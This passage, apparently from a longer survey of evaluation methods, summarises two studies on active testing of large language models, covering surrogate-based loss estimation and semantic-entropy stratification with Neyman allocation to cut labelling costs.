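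Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate uses a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of further training, and can be a tenth of the size of the model under test. On four text classification tasks, this reduced the error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. It did badly in one case, which they traced to wrong labels in the dataset. They also give a way to estimate the error from a single run, though its 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

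The savings in labels are smaller when the model writes out its answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of the weighted estimate on such answers, and neither beat random sampling. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model. Their own method instead has a smaller model answer each question ten times and sorts the questions into five groups by the semantic entropy of those answers. It then uses an approximate Neyman allocation to divide the labels between the groups.

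This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling on four benchmarks, for example 144 instead of 200 on a corrected version of MMLU. A program can check the answers in all four, and Liu and colleagues expect open-ended answers to be harder because grading them adds errors. The calculated reduction for the running example was similar, at 29%, so a team that already has a fit statistic and a validation table can probably get most of the benefit without a surrogate.
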